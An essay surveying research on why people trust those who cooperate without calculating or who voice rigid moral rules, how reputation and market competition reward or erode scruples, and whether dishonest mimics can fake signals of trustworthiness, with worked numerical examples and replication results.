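The envelope game also predicts when people should not mind a calculating partner. In the example, if the highest temptation were 4, player 1 would never want to give up a relationship worth 5, so her partner could let her look. Hoffman and colleagues compare this to a business partner who could cut someone out of a deal but would lose a much more valuable partnership. Calculation is also tolerable if defection does little damage. If the partner lost 5 instead of 12, he would gain 0.4 a round on average even from a player who defected whenever the temptation was high. People therefore gain extra trust by acting on principle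 mainly where large temptations are rare and giving in to them would do serious harm.

People may also want someone to weigh some considerations and ignore the rest. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that voters want politicians to think carefully about how many people a war would kill, but not about whether it would help them get re-elected. They apply the same reasoning to friendship. In earlier experiments, a gift from a stranger made people more cooperative towards the giver, but a gift from a friend did not. People also took offence when close friends repaid a kindness immediately. If friends are supposed to cooperate without looking, someone who repays a kindness at once seems to be keeping track of favours. These findings fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers already knew about them when they proposed it.

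Taboos may work the same way. Observers disapprove of people who merely consider trading something sacred for money, and they disapprove more the longer those people consider it, even if they eventually make the right choice. Hoffman and colleagues expect such taboos where temptations to defect are large but rare and defection does harm, as in selling a child or betraying a country. They say nobody has tested this yet.

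They also point out that someone who supports a rigid rule may gain trust while the rule harms the rest of society. They conclude that laws enforcing such taboos, including bans on euthanasia, are bad for society. This goes beyond what the model shows, because a rule that earns its supporters trust may also have good reasons behind it, such as protecting patients from pressure to die.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a model that separates trust from social benefit more clearly, because others trust an agent for being reliable, whether or not its principles do any good. People first decide whether to contribute to a collective effort, and others then decide whether to trust them. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust later. People contribute to win trust, so how much good the contribution does has no effect on whether they make it. Contributions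 can therefore persist even when they benefit nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may even demand a costly display from people who claim to have a legitimate excuse.

### Whether people who do not calculate are more trustworthy

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* with two economic game experiments. In the first, people could choose whether to find out how much cooperating would cost them. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these people more than those who cooperated after calculating, and the people who had not calculated did prove more trustworthy.

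People calculate less when they are observed, which suggests that some avoid calculating partly to make a good impression. An opportunist would do that too, and if many did, not calculating would reveal little about a person's character. Jordan and colleagues found that not calculating was still informative in their experiments, but later evidence is mixed.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from papers published in a leading scientific journal between 2015 and 2018. They used 1,018 participants on average, compared with 292 in the originals, and obtained a statistically significant result in the same direction in 14 cases. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Jordan and colleagues' study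 among the failures. The effects in the 12 failed replications averaged about 3% of their original size, so small samples probably don't explain most of the failures. But Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one finding from each paper, so their result casts doubt on only part of the evidence about uncalculating cooperation.

*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five further experiments with a more favorable result. Helping without considering the personal cost again signalled trustworthiness, but punishing someone in the same way did not. The researchers had expected people to want punishers to think about the harm they would do, which could be one reason why haste might be attractive in a helper but worrying in a punisher. An agent may therefore gain trust by refusing to cheat without calculating its own losses, but not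 by being equally quick to retaliate against cheats.

The evidence that people cooperate by instinct is also weaker than it once seemed. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies in which quick decisions were more cooperative than slow ones. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak reported that time pressure made people contribute more to a public good. When other researchers repeated this experiment for the *Registered Replication Report*, they found no sign that time pressure caused people to cooperate. Contributions were about 10 percentage points higher under time pressure when the researchers counted only participants who had kept to the time limits, but the difference could have come from which people kept to the limits rather than from the pressure itself.

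In the envelope game, a partner can learn something from a quick decision as long as cooperative people tend to decide faster, even if time pressure does not make people more cooperative. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro, in which participants thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of those who hesitated. The study shows what people infer from speed, but not whether those inferences are correct.

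### Trust in people who reject a sacrifice

People also reveal something about how they make decisions when they say which acts are wrong. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) examined whether this affects how much others trust a person. They used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger onto the tracks. Participants learned that another person had either accepted the sacrifice because it is better to save five lives than one (consequentialist reasoning) or rejected it because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences (deontological reasoning).

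In Study 1c, 144 people each played a trust game for real money with a receiver who had either rejected or accepted the sacrifice. They sent 59% of their money to receivers who had rejected it and 40% to those who had accepted it. They also expected those who had rejected it to return more, 28% compared with 21%. When asked which kind of partner they would prefer, 74% chose someone who had rejected the sacrifice.

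Most participants would have rejected the sacrifice themselves, so they may simply have favored people who agreed with them. If so, those who accepted the sacrifice should have favored others who accepted it, but they showed no clear preference. There were only about 40 of them, divided between two groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a later experiment, about 110 such people again sent similar amounts to both kinds of receiver. Everett and colleagues suggest that these participants trusted people who rejected the sacrifice but also liked people who agreed with them, and the two preferences cancelled out.

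The researchers also told some participants that the receiver had found the decision very easy or very difficult. The envelope game suggests that someone who struggles before refusing to do wrong should earn less trust than someone who refuses at once. Participants rated people who had rejected the sacrifice lower if they had found the decision very difficult, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who had accepted the sacrifice seemed more moral if they had found the decision very difficult, but investors did not send them significantly more money.

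### Which refusals earn trust

Everett and colleagues found that how much people trust rule-followers depends on the dilemma. In a second version of the footbridge dilemma, the stranger falls through a trapdoor when someone flips a switch, so nobody has to push him. People still placed more trust in those who rejected the sacrifice, but the gap was smaller.

In the switch dilemma, the only way to save the five workers is to divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker. 73% of participants accepted the sacrifice themselves, and they did not trust people who rejected it any more than those who accepted it. In the soldier dilemma, a wounded soldier is caught in a trap and begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants trusted people who thought the commander should kill him more than those who insisted that killing is always wrong.

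The table shows the average share of their money that investors sent.

| Dilemma | To someone who rejected the killing | To someone who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Footbridge (Study 1c)** | 59% | 40% |
| **Trapdoor** | 67% | 56% |
| **Switch** | 53% | 59% |
| **Soldier** | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the switch dilemma could be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 740 people, investors again sent more to those who rejected the sacrifice when the dilemma was the footbridge, but not when it was the switch. When asked whom they would rather play with, 70% of those who had read the footbridge dilemma chose someone who rejected the sacrifice, while 64% of those who had read the switch dilemma chose someone who accepted it.

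Everett and colleagues explain the contrast by how the victim dies. The man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley, whereas the worker on the other track dies as a side effect of saving the five. Someone willing to use a stranger this way might also be willing to use a partner. The switch results also count against the idea that people simply trust whoever holds the majority view, since most participants accepted the sacrifice but did not clearly send more to others who did.

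In the original soldier dilemma, killing the soldier both reduced his suffering and respected his apparent wishes, so either could have explained the result. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier asked either to be killed or to be spared. Participants sent more money to people whose answer matched his request. Among those people, the reason they gave, whether the soldier's wishes, the reduction of suffering or a ban on killing, made no detectable difference to the amount.

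These results only partly support the envelope game. Players in the game ignore what they would lose by cooperating, but the people in these experiments lost nothing by giving either answer. Someone who rejects the sacrifice on the footbridge is ignoring a benefit to five strangers, not a temptation to cheat. Everett and colleagues still regard such judgements as a form of cooperating without looking, because they assume that someone who follows a rule about killing will also treat partners reliably. The soldier dilemma suggests that people care more about respect for the person affected than about rigidly following a rule.

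Later research points in the same direction. In 2021, Jim Everett and a large group of collaborators reported an experiment in 22 countries about leaders' decisions in the COVID-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who took the consequentialist position that it is acceptable to harm some people to save more. But they had more trust in leaders who took another consequentialist position, that everyone should be helped equally wherever they live, than in those who put their own country first.

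### Whether people who voice moral rules return more money

Investors are right to send more money to people who reject the sacrifice only if those people return more of it. Everett and colleagues measured how trustworthy people seemed, and say it is an open question whether those who reject such sacrifices are actually more trustworthy.

In 2017, Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets tested whether people place more trust in those who reject the sacrifice. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records their study as a successful replication of this main finding. Bostyn and Roets also found that people who rejected the sacrifice contributed more in a public goods game than people who accepted it, but did not return more in the trust game. In 2018, Valerio Capraro and colleagues reported a similar gap between expectations and behavior using the trapdoor dilemma. Participants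 expected people who rejected the sacrifice to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers, but those people were neither.

The extra trust can therefore reward people for what they say even if they are no more honest than anyone else. Suppose an investor has 30 cents, the experimenters triple whatever she sends, and every receiver returns 30% of the tripled amount. If she sends 59% of her money to someone who rejects the sacrifice, he keeps 37 cents. If she sends 40% to someone who accepts it, he keeps 25 cents. The first receiver earns 12 cents more for expressing a moral rule that had no effect on the share he returned. The investor gets back only 90% of what she sends, so she loses slightly more with the first receiver.

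If investors in this example played often enough to notice, they would have no reason to keep favoring people who voiced the rule. Investors in the experiments played too briefly to learn this from experience. A scrupulous agent would also gain no advantage over an opportunist who expressed the same moral views, since both would receive the extra money but only the scrupulous agent would feel bound to repay it.

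People's principles may still affect their conduct, despite these results. Someone can say that killing is wrong without saying whether they would keep money that a stranger entrusted to them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people who reject such sacrifices have fewer antisocial traits and are more averse to harming others, which may matter more in other kinds of dealings. The higher contributions that Bostyn and Roets found in the public goods game also suggest that some of the trust may be justified.

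Partners might learn more from someone's rigid rule when breaking it has consequences. Everett and colleagues suggest that someone who claims it is always wrong to lie has little room to excuse a lie, so others can call them a hypocrite if they tell one. Making that claim carries little risk for an honest person, but a dishonest person might prefer a more flexible principle. The risk of being called a hypocrite deters only people who expect someone to find out, so a player who meets a stranger once in an anonymous trust game has little reason to worry about it.

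Generosity may be better evidence of character when people show it before they know it could benefit them. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people choose between a generous and a mean split in a dictator game. Some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it, while others did not. As receivers in the trust game, some could only reveal or conceal their earlier choice, while others could lie about it. Investors were more willing to trust a receiver whose generosity was verified and came before he knew about the trust game than one whose generosity might have been strategic or invented. Mean players who could lie about their choice did so, and then betrayed the investors who trusted them.

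## Which scruples are rewarded and which are not

In Everett and colleagues' experiments, refusing to kill earned people more trust in one dilemma and less in another, depending on what the investors thought was right. In general, conduct is rewarded through reputation when the people who value it can find out about it, choose whom to deal with, and offer something in return.

A builder who refuses to overcharge her customers can expect them to come back. If she also refuses to dump rubble in a stream, the people downstream benefit, but they may have no work to give her. Refusing to dump brings her business only if her customers care about the stream.

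The earlier example, in which cheating brought in 10 but cost an expected 0.3 × 40 = 12 in lost business, assumed that everyone who heard about the misconduct would object to it. If the victims are outsiders and only a quarter of the business would go elsewhere, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Even if exposure were certain, the loss of 10 would only cancel out the gain. Exposure can even bring in business from customers who prefer misconduct, such as a bank's clients who want it to ask no questions about their money.

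### Why a community can reward almost anything

The title of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, summarizes its main result. As Noblit and Hadfield (2023) explain in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, punishment can sustain a costly practice whether or not the practice benefits the group.

Suppose ten people each perform a ritual that lowers their own payoff by 1 and lowers the payoff of everyone in the group, including themselves, by another 0.2. When all ten perform it, each loses 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Anyone who stops gains 1.2 but loses 4.5, because the other nine each impose a penalty of 0.5. Everyone therefore continues, although they would all be better off if nobody performed it. The harm to the group hardly affects each person's decision, because stopping alone reduces the harm each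 person suffers only from 2 to 1.8.

This leaves the question of why anyone would punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors provides a public good, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish.

Reputation avoids much of this problem, because people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation keep the time or resources they would have given. Under an assessment rule like standing, refusing doesn't harm their own reputation either. Noblit and Hadfield discuss a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd in which people withhold help from anyone who breaks a norm. This stabilizes harmful norms as well as beneficial ones. Even a norm that everyone would prefer cannot replace the existing one, because the first people to adopt it lose everyone else's help.

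So Boyd and Richerson's result carries over to public reputations, but the value of the help limits what a community can demand. With the payoffs used so far, exchanging help is worth 2 a round. If people help only those who perform a ritual that reduces their payoff by 1.5, a person who performs it still gains 0.5, compared with nothing for refusing. If the ritual reduced their payoff by 2.5, they would do better to go without the help.

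The result applies less well to partner choice, which reliably rewards only conduct that benefits the chooser. If customers avoid a good builder because she skips the ritual, she may have to lower her price, and anyone willing to hire her gets a bargain. This undermines the norm unless people also shun her customers. Norms that protect outsiders have the same weakness, since customers can also save money by hiring a builder who dumps rubble in the stream.

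Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, notes that tribalism, racism and antisemitism have each been the dominant ethic at various times and places. An agent that refuses to take part in a harmful practice may therefore get a bad reputation for refusing.

Most human norms seem to benefit the groups that hold them. Researchers usually attribute this to competition between groups, but Noblit and Hadfield ask whether a single reformer could change a norm from within by punishing those who follow the old one. Leaving aside any advantage of the new practice itself, people switch only if conflict with the reformer would harm them more than conflict with everyone who still follows the old norm. In a group of ten, the reformer would have to be more formidable than eight other people combined. Noblit and Hadfield call their assumptions highly restrictive.

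### Buyers who pay to protect strangers

People who are harmed by a product they neither make nor buy depend on buyers to care about them. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market in which sellers could either make a product cheaply, which harmed third parties, or pay more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers consistently preferred to avoid the harm, and the more responsible products sold at a higher price.

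In an earlier version of the paper, Bartling and Weber (2013) reported that this behavior generally persisted when sellers faced more competition from each other or when buyers had limited information. Agents that refuse to harm outsiders can therefore get some reward for it even in a competitive market. But a price premium benefits the seller only if it exceeds the extra cost of production, and people may be more attentive to harm in a laboratory than in a supermarket.

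Shoppers usually cannot see how a product was made. An ethical label can help those who care to choose accordingly, if they believe it. Suppose a coffee company sells 100 packets at a profit of 2 each, and paying growers more would cost it an extra 0.30 per packet. Without a label, its total profit would fall by 30. With one, it would break even if it could charge 0.30 more without losing sales, or sell about 18% more packets at the old price. If the label has a smaller effect, the company still bears part of the extra cost.

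Buyers reward support for whatever causes they consider good. In an experiment by Weber and Zhang, sellers spent money to express support for causes their buyers favored, and competition encouraged this.

### How competition can spread misconduct

Shleifer argues that people often blame greed for misconduct that competition has caused. He assumes that business owners value ethical behavior but spend less on it when they are poorer, as they do with most goods. A manufacturer that cuts its costs by employing children can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, so they are less willing to pay extra to employ only adults, and some may have to hire children or close.

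He makes a similar argument about corruption. Suppose an importer owes 10 in customs duty but bribes the official with 4 instead. The importer saves 6 and the official gains 4, so neither has any reason to report it. An honest importer has to compete with someone whose costs are 6 lower. In some countries, senior officials also auction off posts that let the holder collect bribes, and honest candidates cannot afford to bid for them.

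Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem. Some economists expect companies that avoid child labor to be able to charge more eventually, but in the short run, he writes, "people want cheaper shoes". A subcontractor that avoids child labor may go out of business before public opinion changes. Protests work better against companies like Nike, whose brands earn them enough profit to pay for higher standards. He is also pessimistic about regulation where governments have little power to enforce it.

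He still thinks competition probably improves ethical behavior in the long run. It encourages innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. He adds, citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, that people's ethical views become less tribal as they get richer.

Bartling, Valero and Weber tested part of this reply by varying buyers' incomes in a laboratory market. Income growth led buyers to spend a larger share on socially responsible products. This supports Shleifer's claim about customers, but not his broader conclusion, which requires the benefits of growth to outweigh the pressure to cut costs. Growth also comes too late to help a company that loses its business today because it refuses to employ children.

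### When competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a different conclusion about competition. They model suppliers that choose a price and an ethical standard, and care about profit and the harm their products do. Some customers will pay more for a higher standard, some are indifferent, and some prefer a lower one, perhaps because they benefit from harm to someone else, want something that is bad for them, or have been misled.

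Suppose a higher standard makes a product worth 0.40 less to these customers. A supplier that sells 100 units can keep all its customers by cutting its price by 0.40, which costs it 40 in total. This is true whether it normally earns a profit of 8 per unit in a sheltered market or 2 in a competitive one. If the supplier values the harm it prevents at 0.50 per unit, it will maintain the higher standard in both markets.

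If it did not cut its price, it would lose more customers in the competitive market, but it would also lose less profit on each. The two effects cancel out. In Dewatripont and Tirole's notation, the supplier chooses the standard a at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where W′ is the harm per unit that a slightly higher standard prevents, α is how much the supplier cares about this harm, c′ is the extra cost of production and φ′ is the loss to the customer. If customers value higher standards, φ′ is negative. The intensity of competition does not appear in the equation.

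Workers and investors can also support higher standards by accepting lower wages or returns. Suppose a cleaner production method costs 2 more per unit. If customers will pay 1 more, workers will accept 0.6 less in wages and the owner will give up 0.5, the total is 2.1 and the supplier adopts the method. If customers don't know or care about the harm, the total is 1.1 and the supplier doesn't adopt it. People harmed by the product add nothing to this total unless they are also among its customers, workers, investors or owners.

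Bartling and colleagues' finding that competition did not reduce concern for third parties fits the model, but only if suppliers can adjust their prices. Suppose a doctor whose fees are fixed makes a profit of 8 per patient and refuses to write false sick notes. If 5 of her 100 patients leave, she loses 40. If there are many other doctors nearby and 50 patients leave, she loses 400. When prices are fixed, competition therefore lowers standards if customers want misconduct and raises them if customers value good conduct.

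Suppliers also cannot cut their prices below cost for long. If the supplier in the earlier example made a profit of only 0.20 per unit, it could not compensate customers for the 0.40 they lose. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer lower standards and competition is extremely intense, all suppliers end up with the standards of the least scrupulous for-profit supplier. In a market with only nonprofit suppliers, the entry of one for-profit company can cause this.

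In a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, nonprofit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when they paid and replaced managers. This shows a change in priorities, but not necessarily worse treatment of patients. In a more hopeful model by Thanassoulis, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

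Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer partly because they assume that owners care about ethics equally at every income. If an owner valued the harm prevented at 0.50 per unit when she was prosperous but only 0.30 when she was struggling, she would abandon a standard that cost 0.40 per unit when she began to struggle, as Shleifer predicts. Both models imply that suppliers with no profit to spare cannot keep paying for scruples that nobody else supports.

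Competition also affects people who care more about not doing wrong themselves than about how much harm they prevent. Suppose an owner would pay up to 50 to avoid doing something wrong, however many units she sells, and avoiding it costs 0.40 per unit. She refuses if she sells 100 units, since refusing costs her 40, but gives in if she sells 200, when it would cost 80. Competition that increases each company's sales therefore makes her less likely to refuse, while competition that divides the same sales among more companies makes her more likely to. A fully scrupulous owner would refuse at any volume, so competition would only determine whether she stayed in business.

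People may also abandon their scruples because they think someone else will do the harm anyway. In a 2020 experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, participants could either take €10 or save a surplus mouse from being killed. Many more took the money when they were in groups of eight and the mouse could survive only if all eight gave up their €10. Livestock farmers similarly argue that if they stopped using cages, people would import meat from farms that treat animals worse.

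### How the powerful treat the weak

Victims who deal directly with a powerful agent may also be unable to reward good treatment. An agent gains nothing directly from helping someone who can never return the help, leave or complain, as with the cleaner fish's captive clients. Carlsmith's doubt that competition would favor kindness towards the weak applies to such cases.

Nursing homes are a human example. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2021 study of American homes that private equity firms had taken over. In it, Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership increased short-term mortality by 10% among patients in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. This implied about 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years. The homes had fewer nursing staff, yet taxpayers spent 11% more per patient. Many nursing home residents are too frail to judge their care or move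 elsewhere, and somebody else often pays the bill.

A powerful agent's treatment of the weak may show potential partners how it would treat them if they came to depend on it. Suppose a small company can work with either of two large ones. Both treat equals fairly, but one exploits anyone who becomes dependent on it. Fair treatment is worth 10 to the small company, and exploitation would cost it 30. If it has a 20% chance of becoming dependent, the exploitative partner is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The small company should be willing to give up as much as 8 to work with the fair one.

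Batistoni and colleagues found that people who spent more on helping a victim were also more trustworthy, which suggests that people can learn about a partner from such spending.

However, this gives the powerful a reason to treat the weak well only if potential partners can see how they behave and think they might become weak themselves. If the small company had no chance of becoming dependent, both partners would be worth 10 to it and their treatment of weaker companies would make no difference. Similarly, people who buy cheap eggs will never be in the hens' position, so they don't have this reason to avoid farmers who keep hens in cages. People can also be kind to members of their own group and cruel to outsiders, so their treatment of outsiders may be weak evidence of how they would treat a partner.

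The weak can sometimes make their opinion of others matter by acting together. Noblit and Hadfield cite the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of human evolution, in which coalitions of weaker individuals overturned dominance hierarchies like those of chimpanzees and stopped the strong from bullying them. They also mention Egyptian scribes who took collective labor action in the 12th century BCE, and Roman plebeians who sought relief from crushing debts. These groups could organize and had something to withhold. Farm animals, young children and people not yet born cannot organize to withhold anything, so they depend on others to reward those who treat them well.

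## When untrustworthy agents can imitate trustworthy ones

A small company that wants a fair partner has to work out which large companies are fair, and an exploitative one has a strong incentive to behave well until the small company depends on it. Any reward for being trustworthy also attracts agents that intend to cheat. Whether the reward still goes to trustworthy agents depends largely on how much the others must give up to imitate them.

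### What makes a signal hard to fake

A separating signal is one that trustworthy agents find worth sending and untrustworthy ones do not. If both kinds would gain the same reward, R, from being trusted, the signal has to meet this condition:

cost to a trustworthy agent < R < cost to an untrustworthy agent

Suppose a wholesaler gives credit worth 10 to any shop that opens its accounts to him. Opening them costs an honest shop 4 in bookkeeping. A dishonest shop would have to keep a second set of books, which costs 14. The honest shop gains 6 and the dishonest one would lose 4, so only honest shops open their accounts.

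Now suppose that better software cuts the cost of a false set of books to 8. Dishonest shops now gain 2 by showing their accounts, so they do it too, and the wholesaler can no longer use the accounts to tell which shops are honest. If half of the shops are dishonest, and he earns 5 from each honest shop but loses 20 to each dishonest one, he loses an average of 7.5 per shop. He therefore stops giving credit, even to the honest shops, which have done nothing differently.

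Dishonest agents also tend to gain more from being trusted than honest agents do. If a dishonest shop could disappear with goods worth 20, even the original cost of 14 would not deter it from sending the signal. The signal has to cost dishonest agents more than they would gain from being trusted, and honest agents less than they would gain.

A signal can help distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones if it is harder for the dishonest ones to send. An expensive office doesn't meet this condition, because it costs a swindler as much as it costs an honest adviser, and the swindler may earn the money back sooner. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes simulated microbes that use chemical signals to coordinate. Cooperators give off a baseline signal without losing any fitness, while liars lose fitness by producing it. Liars hardly ever appeared in the simulations, and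 then only when signaling and responding both reduced fitness very little.

Helping someone can work in the same way. In the model in *Cooperating to show that you care*, one agent can help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper. In the honest equilibrium, those who help always honor that trust, and those who don't help would have betrayed it. Suppose the helper loses 5 by helping and the recipient gains 10. A helper with a 30% stake in the recipient's welfare gets 3 back, for a net loss of 2, while an agent with no stake would lose the full 5. If being trusted is worth 3 to the first and 4 to the second, only the first will help.

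Receivers can also get better at spotting fakes. In *Shibboleth*'s simulations of mimicry, agents' ability to recognize dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than the cost of the signals did.

### Frank's model of honest people and mimics

With his theory that emotions make people trustworthy, Robert Frank tried to identify a separating signal that people are born with. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observed that a blush may give away a lie, but that people who blush easily can benefit from it when others decide whether to trust them. Guilt stops such people from cheating even when they would gain by it, and the blush lets others see that guilt will stop them.

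In Frank's numerical example, two people who cooperate earn 4 each and two who defect earn 2 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Honest people always cooperate and mimics always defect. The two types look alike at first, but anyone can pay 1 to inspect potential partners and find out who is honest.

An honest person who inspects finds an honest partner and earns 4 − 1 = 3. An honest person who accepts a partner without inspecting earns 4 × h on average, where h is the honest share of the population. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if 4h is less than 3, which means h is below 75%. The table shows what each kind of person earns.

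| Honest share | Honest, inspecting | Honest, not inspecting | Mimic, if the honest inspect | Mimic, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **75%** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **90%** | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

When less than 75% of the population is honest, honest people inspect. Mimics can then deal only with one another, so they earn 2 while honest people earn 3, and honesty spreads. Above 75%, honest people stop inspecting, and mimics earn 2 more than honest people do. Mimics then multiply until inspection is worthwhile again. The honest share therefore returns to about 75% from either side, and neither type disappears.

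At exactly 75%, honest people earn 3 whether they inspect or not. If they all inspected two thirds of the time, mimics would also average (2 + 2 + 5)/3 = 3. Honesty survives in this model, but honest people earn no more than mimics, and everyone earns less than the 4 they would earn without mimics.

Frank states in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that the harder it is to detect character, the more defectors a society will have. In his example, if inspection costs k, honest people stop inspecting when their share of the population exceeds 1 − k/4. At a cost of 0.4, honest people make up 90% of the population. At a cost above 2, an honest person who inspects earns less than a mimic does from another mimic, and honest people die out.

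### Mimics that pass inspection

Economists have debated the theory since Harrington (1989) commented on Frank's paper and Frank (1989) replied. One serious difficulty is that inspection always works in the example. Koliofotis (2021) explains in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that Frank's formal model links honesty to one set of visible signs and dishonesty to another. The model leaves out people who have the signs of honesty but cheat anyway. Such people would earn 6 from partners who had inspected them, and would soon displace honest people.

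Biologists call the underlying idea a green beard, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant that has the beard but not the kindness receives help without giving any. The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued that Frank's model has this weakness.

Koliofotis defends Frank by arguing that if sympathy both stops someone from cheating and shows in their face, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the expression. He calls this a red beard. The defense works only if nothing else can produce the expression, but a good actor can look sympathetic without feeling sympathy.

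Collins (2012), reviewing Frank's 1988 book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotional signals are hard enough to fake. He points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Cheats may be uncommon because people find them out afterwards and tell others, but in that case reputation keeps people honest and emotional signals matter less. The game theorist Binmore (2006) was also unimpressed by later claims that involuntary expressions reliably reveal people's intentions, and complained that old arguments kept coming back.

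Honesty also has trouble spreading when it is rare and its signs are imperfect. Suppose that 1% of people are honest and the rest are mimics, and that an observer recognizes 80% of the honest people but mistakes 10% of the mimics for honest. Among 1,000 people, 8 honest people and 99 mimics will seem honest, so an observer who trusts someone who seems honest will be cheated more than nine times out of ten.

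### How well people predict who will cheat

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can tell who will cheat them. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with one another for money. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. The participants predicted one another's decisions better than chance.

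Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two other replications, by Jeannette Brosig and by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predicted cooperation from someone who cooperated divided by the odds that they predicted it from someone who defected. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were no better than chance. The table shows the four results they calculated from individual data.

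| | Participants | People per conversation | Minutes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brosig** | 143 | 2 | 10 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| **Sparks, first study** | 60 | 3 or 4 | 25 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| **Sparks, second study** | 84 | 3 | 30 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| **Sparks, third study** | 158 | 2 or 3 | 10–20 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |

Across all six experiments, the odds ratio was 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People can evidently predict cheating to some extent, but the results varied a good deal, and the first study found no such ability. The combined ratio falls to 1.99 without the third study, in which players knew that their partners would learn what they had done.

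People also seem to be worse at detecting cheats when they don't know that a game will follow. The title of *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* gives its conclusion. This is awkward for Frank's theory, because would-be cheats in such a conversation have no reason to hide their character, so their faces should be easier to read. People who know about the game may be relying more on what their partners say about it.

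Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) offer a related explanation in *Altruists with Green Beards*. Many people cooperate if they expect their partner to, so two people who have just exchanged promises can often predict each other's choices without reading emotions. The more important finding for honest people is that selfish players in the experiment earned more than conditional cooperators, even though people predicted behavior better than chance. Frank replied in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* that neither their theory nor their evidence threatened his hypothesis.

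A calculation with Frank's payoffs suggests that judging honesty better than chance may not be enough to stop mimics from out-earning honest people. Two honest people who deal with each other earn 4 each, a mimic earns 6 from an honest person who trusts it, and both people earn 2 if either declines. Suppose that nearly everyone is honest, that inspection is free, and that people deal only with those they judge to be honest. If honest people trust 80% of other honest people, two of them will trust each other 64% of the time, and each will earn 2 + 0.64 × 2 = 3.28 on average. A mimic does worse than that only if honest people trust it less than 32% of the time. An odds ratio of 2.19 implies that they would trust it about 65% of the time, so it would earn about 4.6 on average. Even at 3.57, the top of the interval, they would trust it 53% of the time.

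Being more suspicious would not help. If people trusted only half of the honest, they would still trust 31% of mimics at the same odds ratio. Honest people would earn 2.5 and mimics about 3.3. With these payoffs, a single conversation does not protect honest people well enough, so they also need a record of conduct or repeated dealings.

People are worse still at telling whether a statement is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research with 24,483 judges who had no training or special equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, an odds ratio of about 1.4. If 75% of people are honest and an observer with this accuracy picks someone who seems truthful, the chance that the person is honest rises only to about 78%. In Frank's example, that increase is worth 0.1, a tenth of what inspection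 costs.

These errors are also systematic. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that people believe credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who don't look credible. People tend to see a baby face as a sign of honesty and nervousness as a sign of lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people also strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. An honest but awkward person may therefore lose business to a cheat who seems competent.

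### Whether evolution rewarded pretending

The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that human evolution rewarded people more for pretending to be good than for being good. In his account, early humans developed norms in favor of sharing and against fighting, boasting or forming factions within the group. These norms prevented the worst conflicts, but the people who did best appeared to serve the group while secretly plotting with allies. This hidden competition was largely what made humans more intelligent. He sees the same pattern later in history, when war and then capitalism drove change and public morality adapted to suit them.

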